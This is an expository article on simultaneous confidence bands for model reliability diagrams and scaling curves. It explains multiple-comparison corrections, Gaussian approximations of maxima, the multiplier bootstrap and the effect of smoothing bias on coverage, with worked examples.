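# Simultaneous confidence bands for AI calibration and scaling curves

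## What does an error bar on a curve promise?

A simultaneous confidence band is a pair of curves, one above and one below an estimated curve, that contains the whole true curve over a stated range with a stated probability, usually 95%. An ordinary error bar covers the true value at only one point. Statisticians and econometricians have worked on bands for decades, mostly for curves estimated by smoothing scattered data. For example, Hardle and Marron (1991), in *Bootstrap Simultaneous Error Bars for Nonparametric Regression*, built them by simulation and applied them to an economic problem.

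The distinction matters in AI because researchers report much of what they know about models as curves. Two common kinds are the reliability diagram, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and the scaling curve, which relates performance to computing power. People rarely read either plot one point at a time. They look along the curve for where the model is overconfident or where the trend bends, and ordinary error bars don't account for that search.

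### The two plots

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher asks a model many questions and has it give a confidence, such as 85%, with each answer. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 85%, so its points fall near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains.

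The points only fall near the diagonal, though. Verkade (2023), in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*, points out that even a perfectly reliable forecasting system can leave some points off it, because the sample is finite. Weather forecasters met this problem long before AI researchers did. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, gave them "consistency bars", which show how far the observed frequencies would stray if the forecasts were reliable. The diagram estimates the calibration curve, which is the true probability of being right at each stated confidence. Nobody observes that curve directly.

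The samples are often small. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tabulates ten-bin diagrams for five models from 300 prediction-market questions. Some researchers smooth over neighbouring confidences instead of binning them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 questions.

A scaling curve has compute on its horizontal axis, which may be used for training or for answering questions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes how developers fit power laws to the losses (prediction errors) of models trained at different scales, and use the fitted curves to choose architectures and allocate compute. For compute used in answering, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study curves of accuracy against the number of answers a model samples per question before a verifier picks the highest-scoring one.

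### One bin of 100 answers

Suppose a bin holds 100 answers with a mean confidence of 0.85, and 76 of them are right. The estimate is 0.76. It stands in for the model's success rate over all questions of the same kind that it would answer with about this confidence, and a different 100 questions would have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers it is

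$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{100}}\approx 0.043.$$

With samples of this size the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. So the 95% pointwise interval is 0.76 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or ±0.084, and runs from 0.676 to 0.844. The multiplier, 1.96, is the critical value. The interval excludes 0.85, and a researcher who had this one bin in mind from the start can reasonably call the model overconfident there. (The 95% describes the procedure. About 95% of the intervals that researchers build this way contain the truth, and any particular one either does or doesn't.)

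A prediction interval instead covers a result that has not happened yet. When predicting the fraction of the *next* 100 answers in this bin that will be right, the old sample and the new one both contribute noise, so the interval widens by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, to ±0.118. *FARCH* (2026), on forecasting daily electricity load in 48 half-hour steps, warns that a prediction band can have the right coverage averaged over the half-hours and still almost never contain a whole day's curve.

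Some published error bars are neither of these. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' plot comparing models' accuracy with their calibration scores, the bars show the standard deviation over three runs of the same 200 questions. They reflect how much the results vary when a model answers again, but not how much they would vary with different questions.

### How ten bars fail together

Each pointwise 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. If errors in ten bins are independent, all ten intervals cover their true values with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, so at least one misses in about 40% of diagrams. With 20 bins, at least one misses in about 64% of diagrams, even though each interval still has 95% coverage.

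Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) simulated this kind of failure in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*. With 25 unrelated forecasting scores and 400 independent observations, pointwise 90% intervals covered all 25 true values in 7% of runs, matching $0.9^{25}$. Positive correlation raises joint coverage, but they calculated that it is still below 60% for 90% intervals on ten scores with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair.

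The repair is to widen every bar by the same factor. Suppose each of ten independent intervals covers with probability $c$. All ten then cover with probability $c^{10}$, and setting this equal to 0.95 gives

$$c=0.95^{1/10}\approx 0.9949.$$

Each interval may now miss only 0.51% of the time, half of that on each side, which corresponds to a critical value of about 2.80 on the bell curve. This is the Šidák rule. The cruder Bonferroni rule splits the 5% into ten equal parts of 0.5%, which gives 2.81. It works whether or not the bins are independent, because the chance of at least one miss can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. For ten bins, the difference between the two rules hardly matters. When points are strongly correlated, as on a smoothed curve whose neighbouring windows share data, a critical value computed from the joint Gaussian distribution gives a narrower band than either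 rule.

For the 100 answers, a critical value of 2.80 makes the interval 0.76 ± 0.120, or 0.640 to 0.880, which includes 0.85.

So 76 right out of 100 supports a charge of overconfidence under one critical value but not the other, and which one applies depends on how the researcher chose that bin. The gap of 0.09 is 2.1 standard errors. In a single bin of a calibrated model, a gap that large turns up about 3.5% of the time. But a researcher who scans ten bins and points to the worst will find a gap that large about 30% of the time, even if the model is calibrated. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best-looking of several candidates. The chosen candidate's estimate tends to be too favourable, so a bound computed for that candidate alone no longer holds. Simultaneous bounds hold for all candidates together, and therefore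 for whichever one somebody picks.

This protection requires wider bars. Bars with a critical value of 2.80 are 43% wider than bars with 1.96, and narrowing them to the same width takes about twice as many answers per bin. A simultaneous band is also wider than it needs to be to cover any single point at the stated rate. In simulations with survival curves, *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) found that 95% simultaneous bands covered individual points 98 to 100% of the time. But after the first few bins, the bars widen slowly as bins are added. The Šidák critical value is about 3.0 for 20 bins and only about 3.5 for 100.

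Nel's table, which gives counts but no intervals, allows a test on real data. In the diagram for Claude Opus 4.5, the top bin holds 20 forecasts with a mean confidence of 0.946, and 14 of them came true. Nel singles out this bin as evidence of overconfidence. Under the formula above with a critical value of 1.96, the mean confidence falls outside the interval in four of the ten bins, including the top one, but with a critical value of 2.80 it falls inside the interval in all ten.

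But the bell curve is a poor approximation for 20 forecasts when the success rate being tested is close to 1. An exact binomial calculation, with the same correction for ten bins, gives an upper limit of about 0.93 for the top bin. That is below 0.946, so Nel's verdict on this bin holds. The verdicts on the other three bins do not hold under the exact calculation, although the lowest bin comes close. These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which related market questions may not be. These issues matter little for GPT-5.2-XHigh, where 104 forecasts averaged 0.959 in confidence and 34% came true, a gap of about 13 standard errors.

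### Which questions need a band

A pointwise interval is enough, and a wider simultaneous band is unnecessary, when the point of interest was chosen independently of the data. For example, a company that lets a model act alone whenever its confidence is 90% needs to know the success rate at 90%, and a team that has already paid for 16 samples per question needs to know the accuracy at 16.

Questions that begin with "where", "which" or "anywhere" need a simultaneous band. A researcher can test whether a model is miscalibrated at any predicted confidence by checking whether the diagonal leaves the band. Wherever it does, the data establish miscalibration. A researcher can also test whether a trend bends by checking whether any straight line fits inside the band from end to end. If none does, the true curve is not straight, at the band's stated confidence level.

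Choosing the best budget on a scaling curve is the same sort of question, because a budget read off a curve "is chosen after looking at every point", as Sarkar and Baichoo put it. They show that if a band covers the true curve at every budget, the best budget is among those whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit anywhere on the curve. This is because the upper limit at the best budget is at least its true accuracy, which is at least the true accuracy at any other budget, which is at least the lower limit there. The argument requires the limits at all budgets to be right at once, which pointwise intervals don't guarantee.

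Economists have known about the difference between pointwise and simultaneous bands for years, but many ignore it. Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner (2023) observe that practitioners routinely draw pointwise bands around impulse responses (the path an economic variable takes after a shock). Practitioners commonly use these bands as a rough check of hypotheses about the whole path, although the bands cannot directly test such hypotheses.

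### Is the whole curve worth covering?

In *What's wrong with simultaneous confidence bands*, Julian Faraway, who has written several papers on these bands, doubts that they are useful. Even if a band has a 95% chance of containing the true curve, Faraway asks what anyone would do with that fact. Someone who wants to replace the smooth curve with a quadratic would do better to compare a family of increasingly complex formulas. For finding a second peak, a better choice is a tool made for finding features, such as SiZer, which looks for significant rises and falls at many levels of smoothing.

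Faraway's other complaint seems to me the more serious one for scaling curves.

The more serious complaint, at least for scaling curves, is that an algorithm usually picks how much to smooth, and the band shows only how far the curve might move up or down given that choice. Faraway runs two standard smoothers on the same data and regards the difference between the results as the greatest uncertainty. Faraway's follow-up post, *Confidence Bands for Smoothness*, proposes showing that uncertainty instead, by estimating a 95% range for the parameter that controls smoothness and plotting the roughest and smoothest curves in the range. The two curves can differ in how many peaks and valleys they have.

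The objection is weaker for reliability diagrams, where the researcher has one particular curve to test, the diagonal. Faraway agrees that checking whether a proposed function fits inside the bands requires simultaneous bands. The objection still partly applies, because the number of bins is a kind of smoothing choice. Faraway also assumes an analyst who knows the question, but people who publish benchmarks mostly don't know which part of a curve their readers will care about. For a researcher in that position, Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2019), in *Simultaneous confidence bands*, show that the optimal default is a simultaneous band that extends the same number of standard errors at every point.

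Other statisticians like the goal of covering the whole curve but consider it too demanding. Genovese and Wasserman (2007) argue that when the curve's smoothness is unknown, a band that allows for every possibility is so wide that it obscures the differences between reasonable estimates. They propose a weaker kind of coverage.

Hall and Horowitz (2013), in *A Simple Bootstrap Method for Constructing Nonparametric Confidence Bands for Functions*, aim for a band that reaches its stated coverage at most of the points on a curve, not all of them. A smoother flattens peaks and fills in troughs, and this bias is about as large as the random noise, so the usual intervals cover the true curve too rarely. To correct this, they treat the fitted curve as the truth, generate artificial data sets around it by resampling the residuals, and count how often the usual interval covers the fitted curve at each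 point. Where a nominal 95% interval covers less often than that, they raise the nominal level until the simulated coverage reaches 95%. The corrected levels vary from point to point and are noisy, so they rank them, pick one strict enough for a chosen share of the points, and apply it everywhere. They recommend a share of 90%.

In large samples, at least the chosen share of points then each have a 95% chance of being covered. This is still a pointwise guarantee, as Hall and Horowitz say, so it does not apply to a point picked because it looks worst. In their simulations with 100 noisy observations and the chosen share set to 90%, 99.5% of points reached 95% coverage for a gentle curve, but 77% did for a curve with one sharp peak.

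*Confidence Corridors for Multivariate Generalized Quantile Regression* (2014) notes that the method fixes the share of undercovered points but not which points they are. According to Hall and Horowitz, they typically lie close to peaks and troughs, where an analyst can spot them on the plot. This guarantee is reasonable for estimating the general level of a curve but poor for judging whether a scaling curve bends, since their theory puts the undercovered points where the curvature is strongest.

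## How is a band for a whole smoothed curve built?

The Šidák and Bonferroni rules work well for ten separate bins, but a smoothed curve has infinitely many points, so either rule gives an infinitely wide band. A band for the whole curve requires another way to estimate how large the worst error on the curve is likely to be. Statisticians had partial solutions from 1950 onwards and a general one by 2014.

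### The largest standardised error

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Let $X_i$ be its confidence on question $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A kernel smoother estimates the success rate at confidence $x$ by a weighted average of the outcomes:

$$\hat m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,Y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{K\big((X_i-x)/h\big)}{\sum_j K\big((X_j-x)/h\big)}.$$

The kernel $K$ is a weighting function, such as a bell curve, that gives more weight to questions whose confidence is close to $x$. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With a uniform kernel, every question within $h$ of $x$ gets the same weight, and the estimate is the share of right answers in a sliding window.

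A local linear smoother instead fits a straight line to the points near $x$, using the same kernel weights, and takes the height of the line at $x$. The estimate is still a weighted sum of outcomes, like the average of an ordinary bin, but the weights in that sum have a longer formula and some can be negative.

The standard error of a weighted sum is easy to write down. If the outcomes are independent and $Y_i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, then for given confidences it is

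$$s(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(x)^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

For a uniform window that holds $k$ questions with the same success rate $p$, this reduces to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, the formula for a single bin. Dividing the error at each point by its standard error gives a random curve,

$$Z(x)=\frac{\hat m(x)-\mathrm{E}\,\hat m(x)}{s(x)},$$

which econometricians call the studentised process. Its largest absolute value over the range is $W=\max_x|Z(x)|$.

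Now consider a band that extends $c$ standard errors on each side of the estimate. It contains $\mathrm{E}\,\hat m(x)$ at every $x$ exactly when $W\le c$. The critical value of a 95% band is therefore the 95% quantile of $W$, and the whole difficulty is that nobody knows the distribution of $W$. (The expected estimate $\mathrm{E}\,\hat m(x)$ also differs from the true curve by the smoothing bias. The usual way round this is to undersmooth, which means picking a bandwidth so narrow that the bias is small compared with $s(x)$.)

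Simple arithmetic gives a lower bound on the band's critical value. With a uniform kernel of bandwidth 0.1 and confidences from 0 to 1, each full window is 0.2 wide, so the windows centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 share no questions and their errors are independent. The largest error on the curve is at least as big as the largest of these five. By the Šidák rule, the critical value for five independent errors is about 2.57, so the band's critical value must be at least that.

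For an upper limit, suppose the analyst computes the curve at 101 points, 0.01 apart. A Bonferroni correction over those points gives a critical value of about 3.48. The right value for this grid lies between the lower and upper limits, so the bars are 31% to 78% wider than pointwise ones.

A finer grid makes the Bonferroni limit more conservative, raising it to about 4.06 with 1,001 points. Yet moving a window by 0.001 replaces only about 0.5% of its questions, so each extra point adds little new chance of error. A better method has to use the correlation between neighbouring points.

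### Early ways to find the critical value

In *Asymptotic confidence bands for the histogram regression estimator*, Neumeyer, Rabe and Trabs (2025) trace the subject back to Smirnov, who studied bands for densities in 1950. A density is a curve that shows how often each value occurs, such as how often a model gives each level of confidence. In 1973, Peter Bickel and Murray Rosenblatt found the distribution of the largest error in a kernel density estimate.

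Bickel, in *Discussion of Bickel and Rosenblatt's work on Global Measures of Deviations*, explains the intuition, which was Rosenblatt's. Errors at points far apart are nearly independent and Gaussian, since they come from different data. Close to any one point, the standardised error behaves like a stationary Gaussian process, a random curve whose statistical behaviour is the same all along its length. As the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks, the range becomes longer when measured in bandwidths. So $W$ should behave like the maximum of a stationary Gaussian process over an ever longer stretch, and after rescaling, such a maximum follows an extreme-value distribution called the Gumbel. For smooth kernels the result has the form

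$$P\big(\ell\,(W-\ell)\le t\big)\;\to\;\exp(-2e^{-t}),$$

where $\ell$ is a number that depends on the kernel, the bandwidth and the length of the range. Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 gives $t\approx3.66$, and hence a critical value of $\ell+3.66/\ell$. No simulation is necessary.

The extreme-value limit is a poor approximation at realistic sample sizes. *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes* (Hall, 1979) showed that, for the largest of $n$ independent normal variables, the error of the approximation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$, even with the best rescaling. At that rate, halving the error at $n=1{,}000$ requires $n=1{,}000{,}000$. *On Convergence-Rates of Suprema* (Hall, 1991) found the same slow logarithmic convergence for the maxima of stationary Gaussian processes.

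For independent bins, the error of the Gumbel approximation can be calculated because the exact critical value, Šidák's, is known. Neumeyer and colleagues estimate a regression curve by bin averages and use the Šidák value. They also give the Gumbel version, which is consistently too large, so it makes the band too wide rather than too narrow. By their formulas, the Gumbel value is 3.00 instead of 2.57 for five bins, 3.07 instead of 2.80 for ten, and 3.57 instead of 3.47 for 100.

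The bootstrap avoids the formula. Hardle and Marron estimated the distribution of the residuals (the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted curve), drew new residuals from it to create artificial data, and used that data to measure how far the estimate strays across a whole grid of points at once. They showed that the coverage is correct in large samples for any number of grid points. Hall proved in 1991 that a bootstrap approximation is substantially better than the extreme-value limit.

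Sun and Loader (1994), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Linear Regression and Smoothing*, took a geometric route, which works for any estimate that is a weighted sum of outcomes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. Collect the weights $w_1(x),\dots,w_n(x)$ into a vector and rescale it to length one. As $x$ moves along the range, the tip of this vector traces a path on a sphere in $n$ dimensions. The error at $x$ is large when the vector of noise points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector, or in nearly the opposite one. The directions that make the error too large somewhere therefore form a tube around the path and its mirror image, and geometers know how to compute the volume of a tube. For a curve in one variable, with a known noise level, the result is approximately

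$$P(W>c)\approx\frac{\kappa}{\pi}\,e^{-c^2/2}+2\big(1-\Phi(c)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the length of the path and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The last term is the miss rate of a pointwise interval. The first term is the price of covering a range, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a point.

For example, if the data are evenly spread on the unit interval and the kernel is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\kappa$ is about $1/(0.1\sqrt2)\approx7.1$, ignoring the edges. Solving for a miss rate of 5% then gives $c\approx2.80$, which happens to be the critical value for ten independent bins too.

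The formula requires the path to have a finite length, so the weights must change smoothly with $x$. This rules out the uniform kernel, whose weights jump whenever a question enters or leaves the window. The formula also assumes Gaussian noise, which right-or-wrong answers don't have, so the analyst still needs an argument that the averages are close enough to Gaussian at all points simultaneously.

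### Matching the maximum at each sample size

For some curves, that argument is fairly simple because the distribution of the scaled error curve approaches a fixed limit as the sample grows. One example is the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the decision threshold changes. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (Hsu and Lieli, 2021) proves that the error in an estimated ROC curve, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges to a fixed Gaussian process, even when the classifier was fitted to the same data. Simulating that process then gives a band.

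The error curve of a kernel smoother with a shrinking bandwidth has no such limit. As the bandwidth shrinks, errors at neighbouring points become less correlated, so the curve keeps getting more jagged. Bickel and Rosenblatt derived a limit only for the curve's maximum.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian Approximation of Suprema of Empirical Processes*, gave up the search for a limit. They compare $W$ with the maximum of a Gaussian process at the same sample size and the same bandwidth. This process, $G$, has mean zero, and its covariance between any two points is the same as that of $Z$. Let $\widetilde W$ be a random variable with the same distribution as $\max_x|G(x)|$. They show how to construct $\widetilde W$ jointly with the data so that

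$$P\big(|W-\widetilde W|>r\big)\le\delta,$$

where $r$ and $\delta$ both become small in large samples. Probabilists call a joint construction like this a coupling.

The proof starts by replacing the continuous range with a fine grid of $p$ points. A maximum is awkward to handle with calculus, because it has a kink wherever the largest entry changes. So they replace the maximum of $z_1,\dots,z_p$ by the smooth function

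$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j=1}^p e^{\beta z_j},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log p)/\beta$. They then use a technique called Stein's method to show that swapping the real errors for Gaussian ones with the same covariances barely changes the average of a smooth function of this quantity.

Matching only the maximum is much easier than matching the whole curve. Earlier couplings matched all $p$ errors, and in a simple case with bounded errors they worked only if $p$ grew more slowly than $n^{1/5}$. The new coupling works if $\log p$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, so the grid can have far more points than there are observations.

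These results are for large samples, and the bounds are weak at the size of a typical benchmark. For kernel estimates with bounded outcomes, the leading term in the bound on $|W-\widetilde W|$ is $(nh)^{-1/6}\log n$, times an unspecified constant. With 1,000 questions and a bandwidth of 0.1, that term is about 3.2 if the constant is one, which is larger than most of the critical values above. The real error may well be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, so the evidence that the method works at this sample size comes from simulations.

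### Why small errors stay small

Closeness of $W$ and $\widetilde W$ does not by itself guarantee the right coverage. If $\widetilde W$ almost always fell very close to the critical value, a tiny difference between $W$ and $\widetilde W$ could determine whether the band covers the curve, and the real coverage might be far from 95%.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2014), in *Anti-Concentration and Honest, Adaptive Confidence Bands*, proved that this cannot happen. If a Gaussian process has mean zero and variance one at every point, and its maximum is finite, then for every value $t$ and every $\varepsilon\ge0$,

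$$P\big(|\widetilde W-t|\le\varepsilon\big)\le4\varepsilon\,\big(1+\mathrm{E}\,\widetilde W\big).$$

They call this an anti-concentration inequality because it limits the probability that the maximum falls close to any one value. If the expected maximum is 2, which is roughly right for ten independent bins, the chance that $\widetilde W$ lands within 0.01 of any given number is at most 12%. This bound is crude, since for ten independent bins the actual chance of landing within 0.01 of the 95% critical value is about 0.3%. But the inequality holds for any number of points and any correlation between them, and it loosens only as the expected maximum grows. For kernel estimates, that growth is no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

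Putting the two results together gives a lower limit on the coverage. Let $c$ be the 95% quantile of $\widetilde W$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}P(W\le c)&\ge P(\widetilde W\le c-r)-\delta\\&\ge P(\widetilde W\le c)-P(|\widetilde W-c|\le r)-\delta\\&\ge0.95-4r\,\big(1+\mathrm{E}\,\widetilde W\big)-\delta.\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the coupling, because $W$ can exceed $c$ only if $\widetilde W$ exceeds $c-r$ or the two differ by more than $r$. The second line separates the cases where $\widetilde W$ falls between $c-r$ and $c$, and the third applies the anti-concentration bound to them. With an expected maximum of 2, a coupling error of $r=0.001$ lowers coverage by at most 1.2 percentage points, plus $\delta$.

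This argument does not need a limiting distribution. Earlier theorists had used the Gumbel limit both to get a critical value and to show that small approximation errors could not change the coverage much. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that even proofs that the bootstrap works had relied on a limit existing. In their approach, the inequality limits how much the errors can change the coverage at each sample size, and a simulation of $G$ gives the critical value. The argument therefore holds even if the distribution of $\widetilde W$ never converges as $n$ grows.

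This is useful because the limiting distribution of the maximum often hasn't been derived. For instance, nobody had proved one for density estimates built from Fourier series or Legendre polynomials. When an analyst lets the data choose the bandwidth, the maximum has to run over the candidate bandwidths as well as the points, and its limit is usually unknown. The method is also more accurate in theory, since its shortfall in coverage shrinks like a power of $n$, whereas the Gumbel approximation improves only logarithmically.

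### Densities, regressions and independence

Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014) prove their bands' coverage guarantee only for densities. Under their conditions the bands are honest, meaning that the guarantee holds uniformly over a class of possible densities, so the sample size needed does not depend on which density is the true one. They say the same techniques work for many other curves, and that they kept to densities for clarity.

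A calibration curve is a regression, since it gives the average outcome at each confidence, so it needs more than the density theorem. The coupling paper gets part of the way. Its results cover kernel sums of the form

$$\frac1{nh}\sum_i Y_i\,K\!\left(\frac{X_i-x}{h}\right),$$

which estimate the regression curve multiplied by the density of $X$. They hold even for unbounded outcomes with enough finite moments. The paper also covers the random part of series regressions, which fit a sum of simple functions such as splines. But a kernel regression divides the sum above by an estimate of the density, and a usable band also needs estimated standard errors and some control of the bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues say that their results are useful for regression bands, but the band that they write out in detail is for a density.

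Others have completed the argument for particular estimators. Neumeyer and colleagues, for example, use the coupling to prove that a band for bin averages is honest, even for curves too rough to have a slope at every point. The proof requires the noise variance to stay above some positive minimum and the number of bins to be in the right range. If the curve has a bounded slope and a single explanatory variable, the number of bins must grow somewhat faster than $n^{1/3}$ to keep the bias small, but slowly enough that the amount of data in each bin keeps increasing.

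All these theorems about curves assume that the observations are independent and identically distributed. For a reliability diagram, this means each confidence-outcome pair is drawn independently from the same population. The underlying coupling inequality for finite grids needs only independence. A benchmark that contains five paraphrases of one question violates independence, and no refinement of the Gaussian approximation fixes this.

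### The multiplier bootstrap

The remaining task is to simulate $G$, whose covariances depend on the unknown noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues do this with a multiplier bootstrap, which keeps the data fixed and multiplies each observation's contribution to the error by a random normal number. Their version is for densities, while the regression version below uses residuals.

1. Choose a kernel, a bandwidth and a fine grid of points. Compute the weights $w_i(x)$ and the estimate $\hat m(x)$ at each grid point.
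2. Compute the residuals $e_i=Y_i-\hat m(X_i)$ and the standard errors $\hat s(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(x)^2e_i^2}$.
3. Draw independent standard normal numbers $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, one for each observation, and compute at every grid point
$$Z^*(x)=\frac{1}{\hat s(x)}\sum_i w_i(x)\,\xi_i\,e_i.$$
4. Record the largest value of $|Z^*(x)|$ over the grid.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and let $\hat c$ be the 95% quantile of the recorded maxima.
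6. Draw the band $\hat m(x)\pm\hat c\,\hat s(x)$.

With the data held fixed, $Z^*$ is exactly Gaussian, because it is a weighted sum of normal numbers. Its variance is one at each grid point. Its covariance between two points $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,w_i(x')\,e_i^2}{\hat s(x)\,\hat s(x')},$$

which estimates the covariance of the real errors. The same $\xi_i$ enters the calculation at every grid point, and this reproduces the correlation between overlapping windows. An analyst who drew fresh multipliers at each point would lose that correlation and end up with roughly the Šidák value for the whole grid. When observations come in clusters, the multipliers have to be shared within each cluster too.

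Running the code on ten ordinary bins provides a check. Separate bins share no observations, so their simulated errors are independent and $\hat c$ should be close to 2.80. Because the quantile comes from a finite number of draws, $\hat c$ typically varies between runs by about 0.05 with 1,000 repetitions and about 0.015 with 10,000. The repetitions take little compute because the smoother never has to be refitted.

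Residuals are slightly too small because each outcome pulls the fitted curve towards itself. In a uniform window of 20 questions, this makes the band about 2.5% too narrow. The analyst can correct for this by rescaling the residuals, but the Gaussian approximation is also least reliable in narrow windows.

### A band for the marginal treatment effect

Economists use these results on a curve called the marginal treatment effect. It gives the average benefit of a treatment, such as going to college, for people on the verge of taking it, plotted against how reluctant they are for reasons the researcher cannot observe. If the curve falls, the people most inclined to take the treatment gain the most from it. Earlier researchers found a falling curve for college attendance in the United States. They found a rising one for early childcare in Japan, which suggests that the children who would benefit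 most are less likely to attend. Researchers are interested in the shape of the curve, but *A Uniform Confidence Band for the Marginal Treatment Effect Function* (Tsuda, Jin and Okui, 2026) reports that these studies drew only pointwise intervals.

The marginal treatment effect is the slope of a regression curve, and Tsuda and colleagues estimate it by fitting a quadratic around each point and taking its slope there. They couple the largest standardised error to the maximum of a Gaussian process using the 2012 result. Then they replace that process with a stationary one, whose correlations depend only on the kernel and the bandwidth. This lets them skip the bootstrap. For a range from $a$ to $b$, their critical value $c$ solves

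$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\kappa}{\pi}\,e^{-c^2/2}\right)=0.95,\qquad\kappa=\sqrt\lambda\,\frac{b-a}{h},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the kernel and equals 1.5 for a bell-shaped one. The expression inside the exponential is, apart from its sign, the first term of the tube formula. In their simulations the range runs from 0.15 to 0.85 and the average bandwidth is about 0.054, so $\kappa$ is about 15.9 and $c$ is about 3.03.

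A simulation study tested four kinds of band on 1,000 data sets of 3,000 observations each. The results below are for 95% bands and a true curve that rises.

| Method | Average critical value | Share of data sets in which the band covered the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1.96 | 42.7% |
| Tsuda and colleagues' formula | 3.03 | 95.1% |
| Multiplier bootstrap | 3.15 | 96.3% |
| Gumbel limit | 4.08 | 99.8% |

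The Gumbel band is about a third wider than the formula's band and almost always covers the curve. When the true curve is flat, the formula's coverage drops to 93.4%, while the bootstrap's is still 95.7%. The formula is roughly ten times faster to compute, and the paper does not prove that the bootstrap is valid for this estimator. The test conditions favour both methods, because the data are independent and the true curve is smooth.

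Tsuda and colleagues then reanalysed a study of rural electrification in South Africa. The outcome is the change in women's employment between 1996 and 2001. The steepness of the land affects the cost of laying power lines, so it helps to separate the effect of electricity from other differences between communities. With 1,647 communities, the estimated effect declines mildly over much of the range, as it would if the communities most likely to get electricity gained the most from it. Their simultaneous band is too wide to establish that the effect falls steadily, and several other shapes also fit within it.

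## What if smoothing distorts the curve?

The Gaussian approximation describes how much a smoothed estimate varies around its own average, $\mathrm{E}\,\hat m(x)$. That average is a smoothed version of the true curve, and the two differ wherever the true curve bends. A 95% band can therefore miss the true curve far more than 5% of the time, even if its critical value is exactly right.

### The size of the bias

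Suppose a model's confidences are evenly spread and the smoother has a uniform kernel with bandwidth $h$. Near $x$ the true curve is approximately

$$m(x+u)\approx m(x)+m'(x)\,u+\tfrac12 m''(x)\,u^2.$$

Across the window, $u$ averages to zero and $u^2$ averages to $h^2/3$. The smoothing bias is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}\,\hat m(x)-m(x)\approx\frac{m''(x)\,h^2}{6}.$$

(Unevenly spread confidences add a term that depends on the slope. A local linear smoother removes that term but not the one above.)

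The window holds about $2nh$ questions, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(2nh)}$. Doubling the bandwidth makes the bias four times as large and divides the standard error by 1.4, so the ratio of bias to standard error grows 5.7-fold.

For example, an overconfident model's true success rate might be the square of its confidence, so that it is right 25% of the time when it is 50% confident. The curve's second derivative is then 2 everywhere. With a bandwidth of 0.2, smoothing biases the estimate upward by 1.3 percentage points, so the estimate at 50% confidence centres on 26.3%. With 2,500 questions, the standard error there is also 1.3 points.

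Hall and Horowitz give the resulting coverage of a 95% pointwise interval when the bias is $b$ standard errors:

$$\Phi(1.96+b)-\Phi(-1.96+b).$$

At $b=1$, coverage is 83%. With the same bandwidth, coverage is 90% for 1,000 questions but 49% for 10,000, because the interval narrows while the bias stays the same. Bias lowers the coverage of simultaneous bands more. If ten independent estimates each have a bias of one standard error, a band with a critical value of 2.80 covers all ten true values about 69% of the time instead of 95%.

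Analysts normally narrow the bandwidth $h$ as data accumulate, but the usual rule for doing so does not eliminate the bias from smoothing. It minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. The squared bias grows like $h^4$ and the variance shrinks like $1/h$, so at the minimum the bias is half a standard error. In *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, Armstrong and Kolesár (2016) calculate that a 95% interval then has a worst-case coverage of 92.1%, which is tolerable, but that this falls to 71.9% if the bandwidth is 50% too wide.

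An ordinary bootstrap doesn't fix this. It can estimate the bias, but Hall and Horowitz point out that the noise in that estimate is as large as the bias. They also note that some textbooks ignore the bias, and that one calls the resulting bands "variability bands", which is accurate because they don't account for bias.

### What an honest band has to cover

Any guarantee needs a limit on how sharply the true curve can bend. Let $\mathcal F(M)$ be the class of curves whose slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$:

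$$|f'(x)-f'(x')|\le M\,|x-x'|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

For a curve with a second derivative, $M$ is a bound on its size. A 95% band $C_n$ is honest over this class if

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\inf_{f\in\mathcal F(M)}P_f\big(f(x)\in C_n(x)\text{ for every }x\big)\ge0.95.$$

The order of the infimum and the limit matters. At each sample size, the infimum is the band's coverage for the curve in the class that it covers worst, and even that coverage has to reach 95% in the limit. A weaker guarantee fixes the curve first and then lets the sample grow. The band is then valid once the sample is large enough, but how large depends on the unknown curve, so nobody can tell whether 1,000 questions are enough. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) calls such bands dishonest.

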